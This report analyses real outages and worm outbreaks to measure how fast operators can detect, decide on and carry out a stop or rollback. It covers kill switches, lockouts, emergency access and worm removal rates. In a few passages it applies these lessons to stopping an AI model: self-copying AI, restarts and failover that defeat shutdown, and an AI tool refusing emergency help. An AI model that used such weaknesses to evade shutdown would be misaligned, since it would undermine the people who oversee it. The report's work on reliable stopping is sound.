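| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers began restarting the programs that manage AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Those programs were back in contact with every server |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers started normally again |
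| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's official end of the outage |
| 4:05 a.m., 21 October | Staff restored the last data-analysis clusters |

The original fault lasted 2 hours 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the official outage. Systems that had fallen behind during that time caused the rest.

The largest delay involved the programs that manage AWS's physical servers. Each program holds a "lease" on the servers it manages and renews it with a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers that were already running kept running. But until a physical server without a lease got a new one, it could not accept new virtual servers, and those already on it could not change state, for example by shutting down.

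When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that attempts expired before the managers could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The managers were fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no procedure for it, and engineers spent nearly two hours trying other things before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected managers, which emptied their queues.

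This led to a second backlog, in which new virtual servers started but received their network settings late. The system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which share out traffic between servers, brought some of these servers into service before their settings had fully arrived. Its checks then alternated between failing and passing, so it repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off part of this automatic protection, and the connection errors stopped. As in the trading halts of August 2015, a safeguard that responded only to its own measurements made the problem worse.

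AWS also disabled the two faulty naming programs worldwide until it could fix them. Unlike the repairs, this was an outright shutdown. The company could do without the programs for a while, so disabling them does not seem to have caused any trouble.

### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Microsoft had safeguards against this kind of accident. Changes to customers' settings went out in stages, and each stage had to stay within strict limits on errors and delays before the next could begin. After a successful rollout, the system saved the new settings as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

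On 29 October a sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's control software, produced settings that the servers could not handle. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the settings passed every check. The servers loaded them normally and crashed only later, while clearing old settings from memory. By then the rollout had reached every site and the system had saved the faulty settings as the last known good version, so an automatic rollback would have reinstalled them.

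Microsoft's first explanation was different. In the preliminary review quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), the company blamed a software defect that let the change bypass the safety checks. The difference matters because a company can fix a defect that stops checks from running, but checks that run properly can still miss faults that appear only after they finish. A bypass had caused a smaller outage three weeks earlier, on 9 October, when engineers cleaning up by hand accidentally let through faulty data that the safeguards had blocked.

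| UTC | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:41 | Users' connections began to fail |
| 16:04 | Monitoring alerts started the investigation |
| 17:30 | Engineers blocked all further changes to settings |
| 17:40 | Engineers began to install an earlier version |
| 18:45 | Engineers began recovering servers by hand and gradually returning traffic to them |
| 00:05, 30 October | Microsoft confirmed that the disruption was over |

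Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's summary of Microsoft's later review, gives the start time used here. The alert time comes from Mintlify (2025), which puts the start four minutes later than Cambrionix does. The other times come from InfoQ.

The settings had spread in minutes, but rolling them back took more than six hours. On each server, a master process controls the workers that handle traffic, and when the master crashed, the workers stopped too. A restarted server then had to reload the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about four and a half hours.

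Recovery should have taken about one hour. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a second article on the repairs, explains that each server kept a local store of settings already translated into a form it could use. A defect in the recovery process marked this store as invalid, so each server had to fetch and translate the settings again for every customer, including those with no traffic at the time, before it could serve any. Recovery therefore became slower as the customer list grew.

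Microsoft also slowed the recovery on purpose. A notice in Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) describes it as "gradual by design", to avoid overloading the service as dependent systems came back.

Since then Microsoft has added a spare process to every server to test new settings before the working processes load them. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent out deliberately faulty settings. The spare process crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. Microsoft also aims to restart any site, or all of them, within ten minutes, partly by loading the busiest customers' settings first.

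### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot, and the model depends on a file of "features", the traits it uses to make that estimate. A database query produced a new copy of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each copy to its whole network to keep up with new kinds of bots.

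Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the database permissions and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past a fixed limit of 200, and the software that read it crashed.

The engineers were updating the database a part at a time. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as different files arrived. Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. The gradual update, normally a precaution, had made the fault harder to recognise. Cloudflare's public status page also went down at about the same time, even though it ran on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but it made an attack seem more likely.

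Customers first saw errors at 11:28. An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, and staff began investigating a minute later. They spent the next hour and a half mainly on a storage service whose errors were only a symptom. A workaround at 13:05 reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the features file had caused the fault. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing and distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had put an old, working file on the whole network.

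Finding the fault and preparing the fix took almost three hours, and delivering it took six minutes. Before delivering it, engineers had to stop the production of new files, because otherwise another bad file could have replaced the good one within five minutes, much as Knight Capital's router would have replaced any cancelled orders.

Clean-up lasted until 17:06. Some services had to restart, and a backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for about 50 minutes. Earlier, customers on an older version of the software had seen no errors, but that version had scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots had turned real people away.

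Cloudflare's list of repairs includes more global kill switches for individual features. With one for bot detection, engineers could have turned off the faulty part and let traffic flow without it. They would still have had to identify that part first, which is what took them so long.

### How long each stage took

Times in the table below are measured from the start of the disruption. "Decision" is when engineers had chosen the step that ended the original fault or, for AWS, had found its cause. The last row is a September 2026 outage of Microsoft's hosted AI models in Sweden, described in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

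| Outage | Detection | Decision | Delivery | Full recovery | What blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 min | 10 min | 40 min | Up to 2 h 40 min; longer for some products | Restarting programs overloaded a database |
| AWS, October 2025 | Immediate, according to AWS | 50 min | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min; last clusters 28 h 17 min | Expired leases, then one backlog after another |
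| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | 23 min | 1 h 59 min | Gradual, from about 2 h 50 min | 8 h 24 min | Contaminated backup; servers reloaded all settings |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 56 min | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min | Engineers suspected an attack |
| Azure OpenAI, September 2026 | 14 min | 5 h 37 min | 5 h 55 min | 5 h 55 min | Health checks kept restarting the servers |

Detection was fast in every case, because a service that stops answering is much easier to notice than an AI model that gives bad answers. The time to reach a decision varied most, from ten minutes to more than five and a half hours. It depended mainly on how easily engineers could find the cause.

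The recovery times are a poor estimate of how long it takes to switch a system off, because these companies were trying to restore their services. Someone who only wants to stop a program does not need to reload its settings or work through its backlog, and does not always need to know why it is misbehaving. The recovery times still matter because an operator who expects a stop to disrupt service for a day will hesitate longer before ordering one.

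### Restart overload

Several of these recoveries stalled because too many machines came back at once. Suppose 12,000 copies of a program restart together, and each has to read its settings from a database that can answer 1,000 requests a second. In the first second, 11,000 requests fail. If the copies that failed all wait exactly one second and try again, their 11,000 requests arrive together. At best, the database clears the backlog in 12 seconds. But an overloaded database often slows down and spends time on requests whose senders have already given up, so the backlog may never clear.

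The standard remedy is for each copy to wait a random time before retrying. If n copies spread their requests evenly over W seconds, the database receives about n/W requests a second. It can keep up if this is less than its capacity c, so W must exceed n/c, which is 12 seconds here.

A single copy has no count of the others waiting, so it cannot calculate W. It doubles the window after each failure, from one second to two, four, eight and sixteen, and retries at a random moment within it. With a sixteen-second window, all 12,000 copies together would send about 750 requests a second, which the database could answer. Engineers call this randomised exponential backoff. Doubling the wait without the randomness would not help much, because all the copies would still retry at the same moment.

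Google's Service Control lacked this feature, and the company promised to check its other systems for the same omission. It works only if every program that might retry has it. When some lack it, engineers have to limit the traffic themselves, as they did at Google and AWS.

The Swedish outage on 29 September 2026 shows a kind of overload that spacing out retries may not end on its own. Microsoft was updating an internal service at a busy time of day, and the update cleared the service's caches, its local copies of frequently used information. This and two other defects caused the service to send almost every lookup to another program, which ran out of network connections as its traffic rose to about 20 times the normal level.

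An automatic health check then turned a surge into an outage of nearly six hours. The check restarted any server that could not connect to the database. Every restart left fewer servers to carry the load, so more of them failed the check. Engineers tried adding servers, memory and processing power, without success. At 15:40 UTC they changed the check so that it no longer depended on the database, and service recovered within 18 minutes. They did not identify the update that had triggered the disruption until 16:30, after service had recovered.

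Automatic restarts are useful when a program crashes, but they also make it harder to stop the program deliberately. If an operator halts a program's copies without first turning off the software that restarts them, the copies may be running again moments later.

Systems that move work between sites create a similar difficulty. On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in the London region lost its outside power, and its generators failed to start. The batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m. local time. Google Cloud (2026) reports that within minutes software was moving work to neighbouring sites, where the sudden demand caused errors and delays. One data-processing service was sending new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Customers want their work to move when a building loses power, but this also means that cutting the power to one building would not reliably stop a program designed to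 survive an outage.

Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., but it took until 1:08 p.m. for 99.5% of the virtual machines to be running again. Storage devices had lost power without shutting down properly, and engineers delayed other services until the devices had recovered, to avoid losing data.

### Fast stops and slow rollouts

An order to stop or roll back is also a change, and operators have to decide how cautiously to send it. Cloudflare replaced its bad file everywhere in six minutes, using the distribution system that had spread it. Microsoft rolled back more cautiously on 30 September 2026, after a large batch of postponed updates resumed at once and overloaded the control plane for its network gateways. These gateways connect customers' networks to Microsoft's cloud. Engineers took 3 hours 25 minutes to decide on a rollback and another 80 minutes to begin it. They tried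 it in one region first, then finished the rest within an hour of starting.

Some of those gateways had restored their connections by 22:36 UTC, more than an hour before the engineers settled on a rollback. After failing to fetch their settings for about 30 minutes, they had automatically switched to the last working version stored on the machine. A machine that already has a safe setting and a rule for when to use it can switch without waiting for an order. The rule works only for faults the machine can detect by itself, such as a missing reply.

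Operators also have to choose what happens when a check stops working. After its 2025 outage, Google said it would redesign Service Control to "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. This is reasonable for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers use more than their share. In February 2026 a faulty change disrupted the safety filter for Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud reports that customers received errors until a rollback and extra capacity restored the service, 1 hour 58 minutes after the trouble began. Letting requests through unfiltered would have avoided many of those errors, but the models would have run without one of their protections.

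Slower rollouts limit how far a fault can spread, but they can also delay the fix. Before the October outage, a settings change took five to ten minutes to reach every Azure Front Door site. Microsoft lengthened this to about 45 minutes after the outage, then cut it to about 20 by March 2026. A stop order sent through the same stages would take just as long. An operator can keep a faster route for emergencies, but a mistake sent that way would reach every machine before anyone could catch it.

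## When the off switch depends on what has failed

A fast route for stop orders helps only if staff can reach it during the fault. To send an order, an engineer usually has to hear about the emergency, talk to colleagues, perhaps get into a building, look up the address of a control server, connect to it and log in. If any of these steps depends on the company's own systems, the fault that makes the stop necessary can also prevent the engineer from ordering it.

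Companies usually get into this position by using their own products. A phone company gives its staff its own phones, and a firm that sells login software uses it for its own employees. In February 2017 a fault at Google logged out 350 million users. According to *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, teams had expected to manage such an incident over Google's own chat and video services, which needed the same logins. Full recovery took about 12 hours. A company that relies on an AI tool in an emergency can have the same problem if the tool refuses to help with what looks like an attack.

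A backup that shares a part with the main system protects much less than it seems to. Suppose a backup route is down 1% of the time. If it fails independently of the main network, it will be unavailable in one emergency out of a hundred. But if half of the main network's failures start in the name lookup system, and the backup uses the same system, it will be unavailable in just over half of emergencies.

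### Locked out by the login service

Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 is the mildest of these cases, because the company had a kill switch and a second way to reach it. At 13:42 UTC an automatic process released a new rule for the firewall that filters out attacks on customers' websites. The rule contained a search pattern that could take an enormous number of steps to check. The rule reached machines worldwide within seconds and used up their processing power, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

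The kill switch, called "global terminate", disables a single component everywhere. According to *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), engineers first suspected an attack, identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and proposed using the switch at 14:02. But they couldn't log in to their internal control panel, because logins went through Access, a Cloudflare product that the faulty rule had taken down. They also needed a bypass to reach other internal systems, and few had practised using it. They triggered the switch at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

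Finding the cause therefore took 18 minutes, and getting in and sending the order took five. The engineers also found that some colleagues had lost their access altogether, because a security feature disabled the credentials of people who rarely used the control panel. This is sensible for everyday accounts, since a thief can use a forgotten one unnoticed, but people who rarely use the control panel may need it in an emergency.

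The switch turned off only the firewall, and Cloudflare's other protections kept working. Engineers could then test a repair in one city before turning the firewall back on at 14:52. The planned rollback would have been slower, because it required them to build the firewall software twice.

### Locked out by overload

A control system can also be running but too busy to use. At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time on 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance software started a routine job at one site. A bug allowed the job to shut down programs at several sites at once, including the control plane for parts of Google's network (Google Cloud, 2019). The network ran normally on its existing settings for a few minutes. Then some routes between sites disappeared, and the affected regions lost more than half their network capacity.

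Alerts reached engineers within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete with customers' traffic for the remaining network capacity. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities designed to withstand catastrophic failures. Others lowered the priority of less important traffic to free capacity. By 1:01 p.m. they had found the cause and halted the maintenance software.

Google does not say how much of those 76 minutes engineers spent struggling with the tools and how much they spent working out the problem. Either way, lack of access explains less than a third of the outage, which lasted 4 hours 25 minutes. Halting the maintenance software did not bring back the control plane, which had lost its settings when it shut down. Engineers had to rebuild the settings, and capacity did not start to return until 3:19 p.m.

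An outage at OpenAI on 11 December 2024 shows much more clearly how an off switch can depend on what has failed. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how a new monitoring program caused thousands of machines to send demanding requests to the control plane at the same time. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. They only needed to remove the program, but that had to be done through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond.

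Engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters of machines to reduce the number of requests, blocked new administrative requests, and gave the control plane more computing power. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38 p.m. Engineers had found the cause in three minutes but needed another 80 to get the first cluster back, mostly because they were locked out.

OpenAI's name lookup also depended on the control plane. Each machine stored addresses temporarily, so services kept working until these expired over about 20 minutes. The delay hid the damage while the faulty program was still spreading to more clusters.

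### Locked out of the building

Facebook's engineers lost remote access completely on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres. The command instead disconnected the whole backbone. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking it.

Facebook's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook, were in facilities smaller than its data centres (Facebook, 2021). Each server withdrew its own route from the internet if it could not reach the data centres, to keep users away from a facility with a bad connection. With the backbone gone, all the servers withdrew their routes at once. They were still running, but nobody could reach them. Without name lookup, many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages also stopped working.

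Facebook had out-of-band access, a way to reach and command machines that does not depend on the network or service that has failed. This access was down too, and the company has not explained why. A contributor to NANOG (2021), a mailing list for network engineers, asked whether the out-of-band access had also relied on Facebook's name lookup.

Facebook then had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was designed to be difficult to alter even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees were also locked out of offices because the security login ran on Facebook's own systems. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) puts the first visible routing changes at about 15:40 UTC and the outage at nearly six hours. Facebook has not published a breakdown of that time, but getting in was probably a large part of the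 delay, because its engineers could not confirm the fault until they were on site.

Staff at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost the use of their phones as well. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, they deleted a filter from some of the company's routers, which then flooded the network's core routers with more data than they could hold. The core crashed within 15 minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

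Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the same core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most employees used Rogers for both mobile and internet service, so even assembling the response team was hard. Staff reached the operations centre after 2 hours 7 minutes. Rogers took almost five hours to send out SIM cards from rival networks so that people at remote sites could talk to the centre.

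Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. At first, they could not read the error logs on the failed routers. They had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse, so they concentrated on the core routers instead of the ones flooding them. Rogers (2022) told the regulator that its team regained access to the network before it began tracing the fault. Xona Partners put the loss of access at several hours, but the public versions of both documents omit the time when access returned. Once staff knew the cause, they restored service to the first large group of customers in about two hours.

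| Outage | Finding the cause | Regaining access | Total disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 18 min | 5 min, including sending the order | 27 min |
| Google Cloud, June 2019 | 76 min, including time lost to failing tools | Not given separately | 4 h 25 min |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 min after the first alert | About 80 min until the first cluster recovered | 4 h 22 min |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Confirmed only on site | Not published | Nearly 6 h |
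| Rogers, July 2022 | About 14 h, including time without access | Several hours | About 26 h |

Losing access delays the stop order, and at Facebook and Rogers it also cut engineers off from the evidence they needed to decide what to stop. Engineers in the 2025 cloud outages could at least see their own machines.

### Separate ways in

Rogers has since built a management network with its own equipment, separate from the network that carries customers' traffic. It bought backup internet connections from other companies for its operations centre and other important sites, and gave everyone on its emergency teams a SIM card from another network. Rogers has not published what this cost, but a second network costs far more than SIM cards. Rogers expected to spend $261 million on a related project to give its mobile and fixed-line services separate cores, so that one fault cannot take down both.

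Emergency accounts, often called "break-glass" accounts, let staff in when the normal login fails. Google also has secure "panic rooms" with backup access to its running systems. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an incident in which a faulty setting made nearly all of its public services crash repeatedly, along with many internal tools. Some engineers thought the office network had failed and went to the panic rooms. The backup communications and simple text-based tools worked, although engineers needed more practice with the tools. Google was also lucky that the engineer who had sent out the setting was watching a staff chat channel, saw the complaints and reversed the change within five minutes.

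Some stops work without anyone logging in. An engineer can set a router to return to its old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a certain time. If a change cuts the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router undoes the change. Rogers had not set this up on the routers involved in its outage, though Xona Partners could not tell whether it would have prevented the outage. Walcer and colleagues mention a cruder method from Google, where an engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging the desktop computer that was sending out a bad change.

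Attackers could also use any extra way into a system. An emergency account is especially valuable to them because it has to work without some of the usual identity checks. Facebook acknowledged that its security had slowed the recovery but considered this a worthwhile tradeoff for better daily protection, since such outages should be rare. That choice is reasonable when the main harm is that a service is unavailable, but harder to defend when the system does more harm every minute it runs, as Knight Capital's router did.

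Separating the management network can also improve security. Xona Partners points out that a dedicated network is easier to protect than one that also carries customers' traffic, because customers normally cannot reach it. Its outside connections still need guarding, and an intruder who got in could command equipment across the whole company.

Staff are also most likely to need emergency access when they cannot rule out an attack. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack at first, and Rogers' technology chief warned two rival companies about possible cyberattacks a little over an hour into the outage. Relaxing the login rules at that point could let an intruder in. It is safer to decide beforehand who may use the emergency route and to limit what it can do. If a credential can only turn components off, someone who steals it can cause an outage but cannot use it to install software or copy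 data.

### Whether drills help

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from a data centre in Portland, Oregon, that ran much of Cloudflare's control plane. Cloudflare had practised switching off part of the building but never all of it, according to a statement quoted by Data Center Frontier. When the building lost power on 2 November 2023, other data centres were supposed to take over, but some services turned out to depend on programs that ran only in Portland. The disruption lasted 40 hours (The Stack, *40-hour Cloudflare outage*).

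Cloudflare put other engineering work aside to fix these weaknesses. Less than five months later, on 26 March 2024, the same building lost power again. This time most services recovered within minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (2024). It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice, because the engineers had also redesigned the systems. But the first outage exposed dependencies that the partial tests had missed.

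Facebook regularly runs "storm" drills, in which engineers deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. When the backbone came back in 2021, individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and restarting everything at once could have overloaded the electrical systems. The engineers had practised this kind of restart and brought services back without another major crash. But no drill had simulated losing the whole backbone, the failure that had locked them out.

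Rogers also did better at what it had prepared for. After a 22-hour mobile outage in April 2021, it had learned to let phones reconnect gradually, and doing so again in 2022 made the recovery smoother. But its earlier drills had not revealed that staff would have no working phones or that the operations centre had no backup connection. Since the 2022 outage, Rogers has run tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. Xona Partners recommends going beyond these where possible. Switching off the network would show whether a phone or a login still works, which staff can easily assume in a discussion.

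Realistic drills can cause outages. Google once blocked access to one of a hundred databases to see what depended on it, and within minutes users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. Engineers called off the test, but their rollback failed because they had never tried it. They restored access within an hour using another method they had already tested. The drill exposed the hidden dependencies and the broken rollback while the people who knew about the test were ready to respond.

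A company also has to repeat its drills, because engineers keep adding connections between systems. In 2019 Cloudflare listed poor training on its bypass among the causes of that year's outage. Six years later, after two more global outages, Cloudflare again planned to change its break-glass procedures and remove circular dependencies, in which two systems each need the other to work. Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had finished the work.

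## Stopping software on machines other people own

Facebook and Rogers could send engineers to their own equipment, but a company whose program runs on its customers' computers has to rely on the customers to repair any machine that can't download a fix. Worms are even harder to stop, because defenders usually have no way to send commands to the copies.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs deep inside the operating system and loads early in start-up, before malicious software can interfere with it.

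CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New sensor code went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent data about new attack methods faster and without stages, and customers had little control over when it arrived. The cloud companies that had outages in 2025 also sent data faster than code, and their outages started with the data too.

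At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file. A bug in the program that checks such files let it through. When the sensor loaded the file, the sensor tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike restored the previous version at 05:27, 78 minutes after the release. Of the four cloud companies, all of which own their machines, only Google had a fix in place faster.

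The withdrawal protected computers that were off at the time or connected later, but it came too late for the rest. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 for every minute the file was available.

Each crashed machine still had the faulty file on its disk. When the machine restarted, the sensor loaded the file and Windows crashed again, usually before the machine could download the good version. Some machines stayed up just long enough to download it, so it was worth trying a restart first. Otherwise someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), an alert to customers, identified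 the faulty version by its timestamp of 04:09. The good version was stamped 05:27 or later.

Disk encryption slowed the work further. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles a computer's disk so that a thief can't read it. Because a thief might also try to get in through recovery mode, BitLocker may ask for a recovery key before it unlocks the disk. Each machine has its own 48-digit key. Companies often keep these keys on a central server, which might also have crashed if it ran Windows and Falcon. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported a possible workaround and said that Microsoft had assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers.

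No one has published the total amount of repair work, but at ten minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take about 1.4 million hours to fix.

CrowdStrike measured the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, put the figure at over 97% on 25 July, six days after the crash. By the afternoon of 29 July it was about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). These percentages make the repair look faster than it was, because they include sensors on machines that never crashed. If half of the machines had crashed, a figure of 97% would mean that owners had repaired 94% of them.

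The number of sensors online also can't show when the repair was complete. It normally varies by about 1%, or at least 85,000 machines, from week to week, so on 29 July CrowdStrike could not distinguish the remaining broken machines from ordinary variation. Some of these machines were probably switched off or already replaced, but the count would be the same if they were still crashing.

Sending the file to fewer machines at first would have shortened CrowdStrike's clean-up much more than withdrawing it faster, which would hardly have helped with machines that had already crashed. If the company had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since promised to release such data in stages, starting with a small trial group, and to let customers choose when and where to install it.

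### How fast defenders have to remove copies

CrowdStrike's faulty file came only from CrowdStrike, so the company stopped its spread by withdrawing it. A worm can spread from any infected machine, so defenders have to remove copies faster than the remaining ones make more.

Suppose that in each period every copy makes b new ones, and defenders then remove a fraction r of all the copies. If there are N copies at the start of the period, the number at the end is

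N × (1 + b) × (1 − r)

If each copy of a worm makes b new copies per period, and defenders then remove a fraction r of all copies, the number of copies falls only if r is greater than b/(1 + b). When b is 1, defenders have to remove more than half of all copies each period. Removing a smaller share slows the growth, but the number keeps rising until the worm runs short of machines to infect.

Defenders can also reduce b by patching the flaw the worm exploits or by blocking its traffic. The condition applies to anything that copies itself, including an AI model that could install itself on new machines. A large model would, however, take much longer to copy than a small worm.

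The best measurements of a very fast worm come from SQL Slammer, which began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a weakness in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated its speed from traffic to blocks of unused internet addresses. No one has a good reason to contact an unused address, so almost all traffic to it comes from programs trying addresses at random, as Slammer did. The researchers counted these attempts and scaled up the count to the whole internet.

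Each copy infected about seven machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds, so the number of copies doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, it grew about 133-fold in a minute. The doubling time could be wrong by a second either way, which puts the growth in one minute between about 80-fold and 256-fold.

Defenders would have had to remove half of the copies every 8.5 seconds to keep the number steady. If they had removed a fifth every 8.5 seconds, the number would still have grown about 28-fold in a minute. Even the prepared staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange needed about a minute to manually halt trading.

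Slammer could not keep up this pace for long because its copies soon filled the available network capacity and slowed one another down. At the original pace, a single copy would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm reached its peak of 55 million attempts a second after about three minutes, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. A minute's delay therefore matters much more at the beginning than after ten minutes, when few machines are left to infect.

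Network operators responded quickly by normal standards, and within an hour many were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the blocking relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. If the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm did.

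The total of about 75,000 infected machines is a minimum, because a mistake in Slammer's random-number generator kept some copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were watching. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm could stop searching for new victims after ten minutes and lie dormant. Just identifying the attack would then take hours or days, and defenders might never find many of the infected machines.

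Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and installing it before the attack would have kept Slammer out. Moore and colleagues argued that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic, since no administrator can react in time. Exchanges use circuit breakers for the same reason, but they know in advance which price to watch. An automatic defence against a new worm has to distinguish it from ordinary traffic within seconds, and a false alarm could cut off a working service.

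### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files on the computers it infected and demanded a ransom to restore them. It did much of its early damage in Britain's National Health Service. It spread more slowly than Slammer, and a researcher unknowingly stopped most of its spread on the first day.

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, was on holiday from his job tracking malicious software when the worm began to spread at about 8 a.m. UTC. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is his account of the day. He went out to lunch and got home at about 2:30 p.m. British time, five and a half hours after the spread began, to find reports of infected hospitals across the country.

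He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine. It tried to contact a web address at a domain name that nobody owned, so he registered the name. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such names in the past year, because malicious programs often contact their operators through them. He pointed the name at a sinkhole, a server that receives the traffic infected machines would otherwise send to their operator. Defenders use sinkholes to count infected machines and warn their owners.

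When WannaCry started, it tried to connect to a specific domain. It exited if the connection succeeded; otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files and looked for other machines to infect. Once the domain was working, new copies that could reach it exited without encrypting files or spreading.

Hutchins does not say exactly when he registered the domain name, but it was working before 6:23 p.m. British time. The stop therefore came between five and a half and nine and a half hours after the worm began to spread.

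Confirming that anything had stopped took longer. Another researcher asked Hutchins for the program and was puzzled when it did nothing on his machine. Later, one of Hutchins's employees read the code and concluded that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins then heard that a different researcher thought the registration had prevented it. He ran the program with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the domain and ran the program again, it encrypted his test files.

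Some people assumed the check was a deliberate kill switch. Hutchins thought it was a bungled attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malicious programs in an isolated test environment that answers every web request, even those to unregistered domains. A reply from an unregistered domain would suggest that the program was being studied. Another malicious program, Necurs, checks five random domains and exits only if all five return the same IP address. WannaCry checked one fixed domain, so registering it made copies of the worm exit all over the world.

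The registration did not decrypt the files WannaCry had already encrypted, just as stopping Knight Capital's router did not undo its trades. The registration also did not fix the weakness in Windows that had let the worm in. Microsoft released a patch even for Windows XP and other versions it had stopped supporting, but owners still had to install it.

The domain has to stay online because copies of the worm remain on infected machines, and each copy checks it again when it starts. If the domain lapsed or its server failed, those copies could start encrypting and spreading again. The same could happen inside a company that blocked the domain because it looked suspicious. Hutchins credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with helping to prevent anyone from mistaking his sinkhole for the criminals' server. On the day itself, the sinkhole servers nearly reached their maximum load, partly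 because a botnet that his team had diverted to them the week before was using up their bandwidth.

Hutchins also warned that attackers could remove the check and release the worm again. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that was largely the same but checked a different domain name. Check Point's researchers registered that name too, and soon about one machine a second was connecting to it. Registering a name stops only the versions that check it, so this method would not stop a version with no check.

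### Worms in a software registry, 2025

Modern programs rely heavily on code that other people have written. JavaScript programmers get much of this code from npm, a public registry owned by GitHub, where developers publish reusable pieces of code called packages. Installing one package usually installs others that it depends on. Installation can also run a script on the developer's computer, which may hold the passwords and access tokens the developer uses to publish packages.

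In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through software packages. An infected package stole the credentials of a developer who installed it, and the worm used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. Each new victim could give it access to dozens more.

The registry's owner can remove infected packages from the place where everyone downloads them, an option that defenders against Slammer and WannaCry did not have. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the first warning to 14 September. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Blocking uploads matters at least as much as removal, because it reduces the number of new copies each infection can make. Pulsedive's *NPM Compromise* cites the security company GitGuardian, which observed activity from 03:46 on 15 September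 to 13:42 the next day, about 34 hours.

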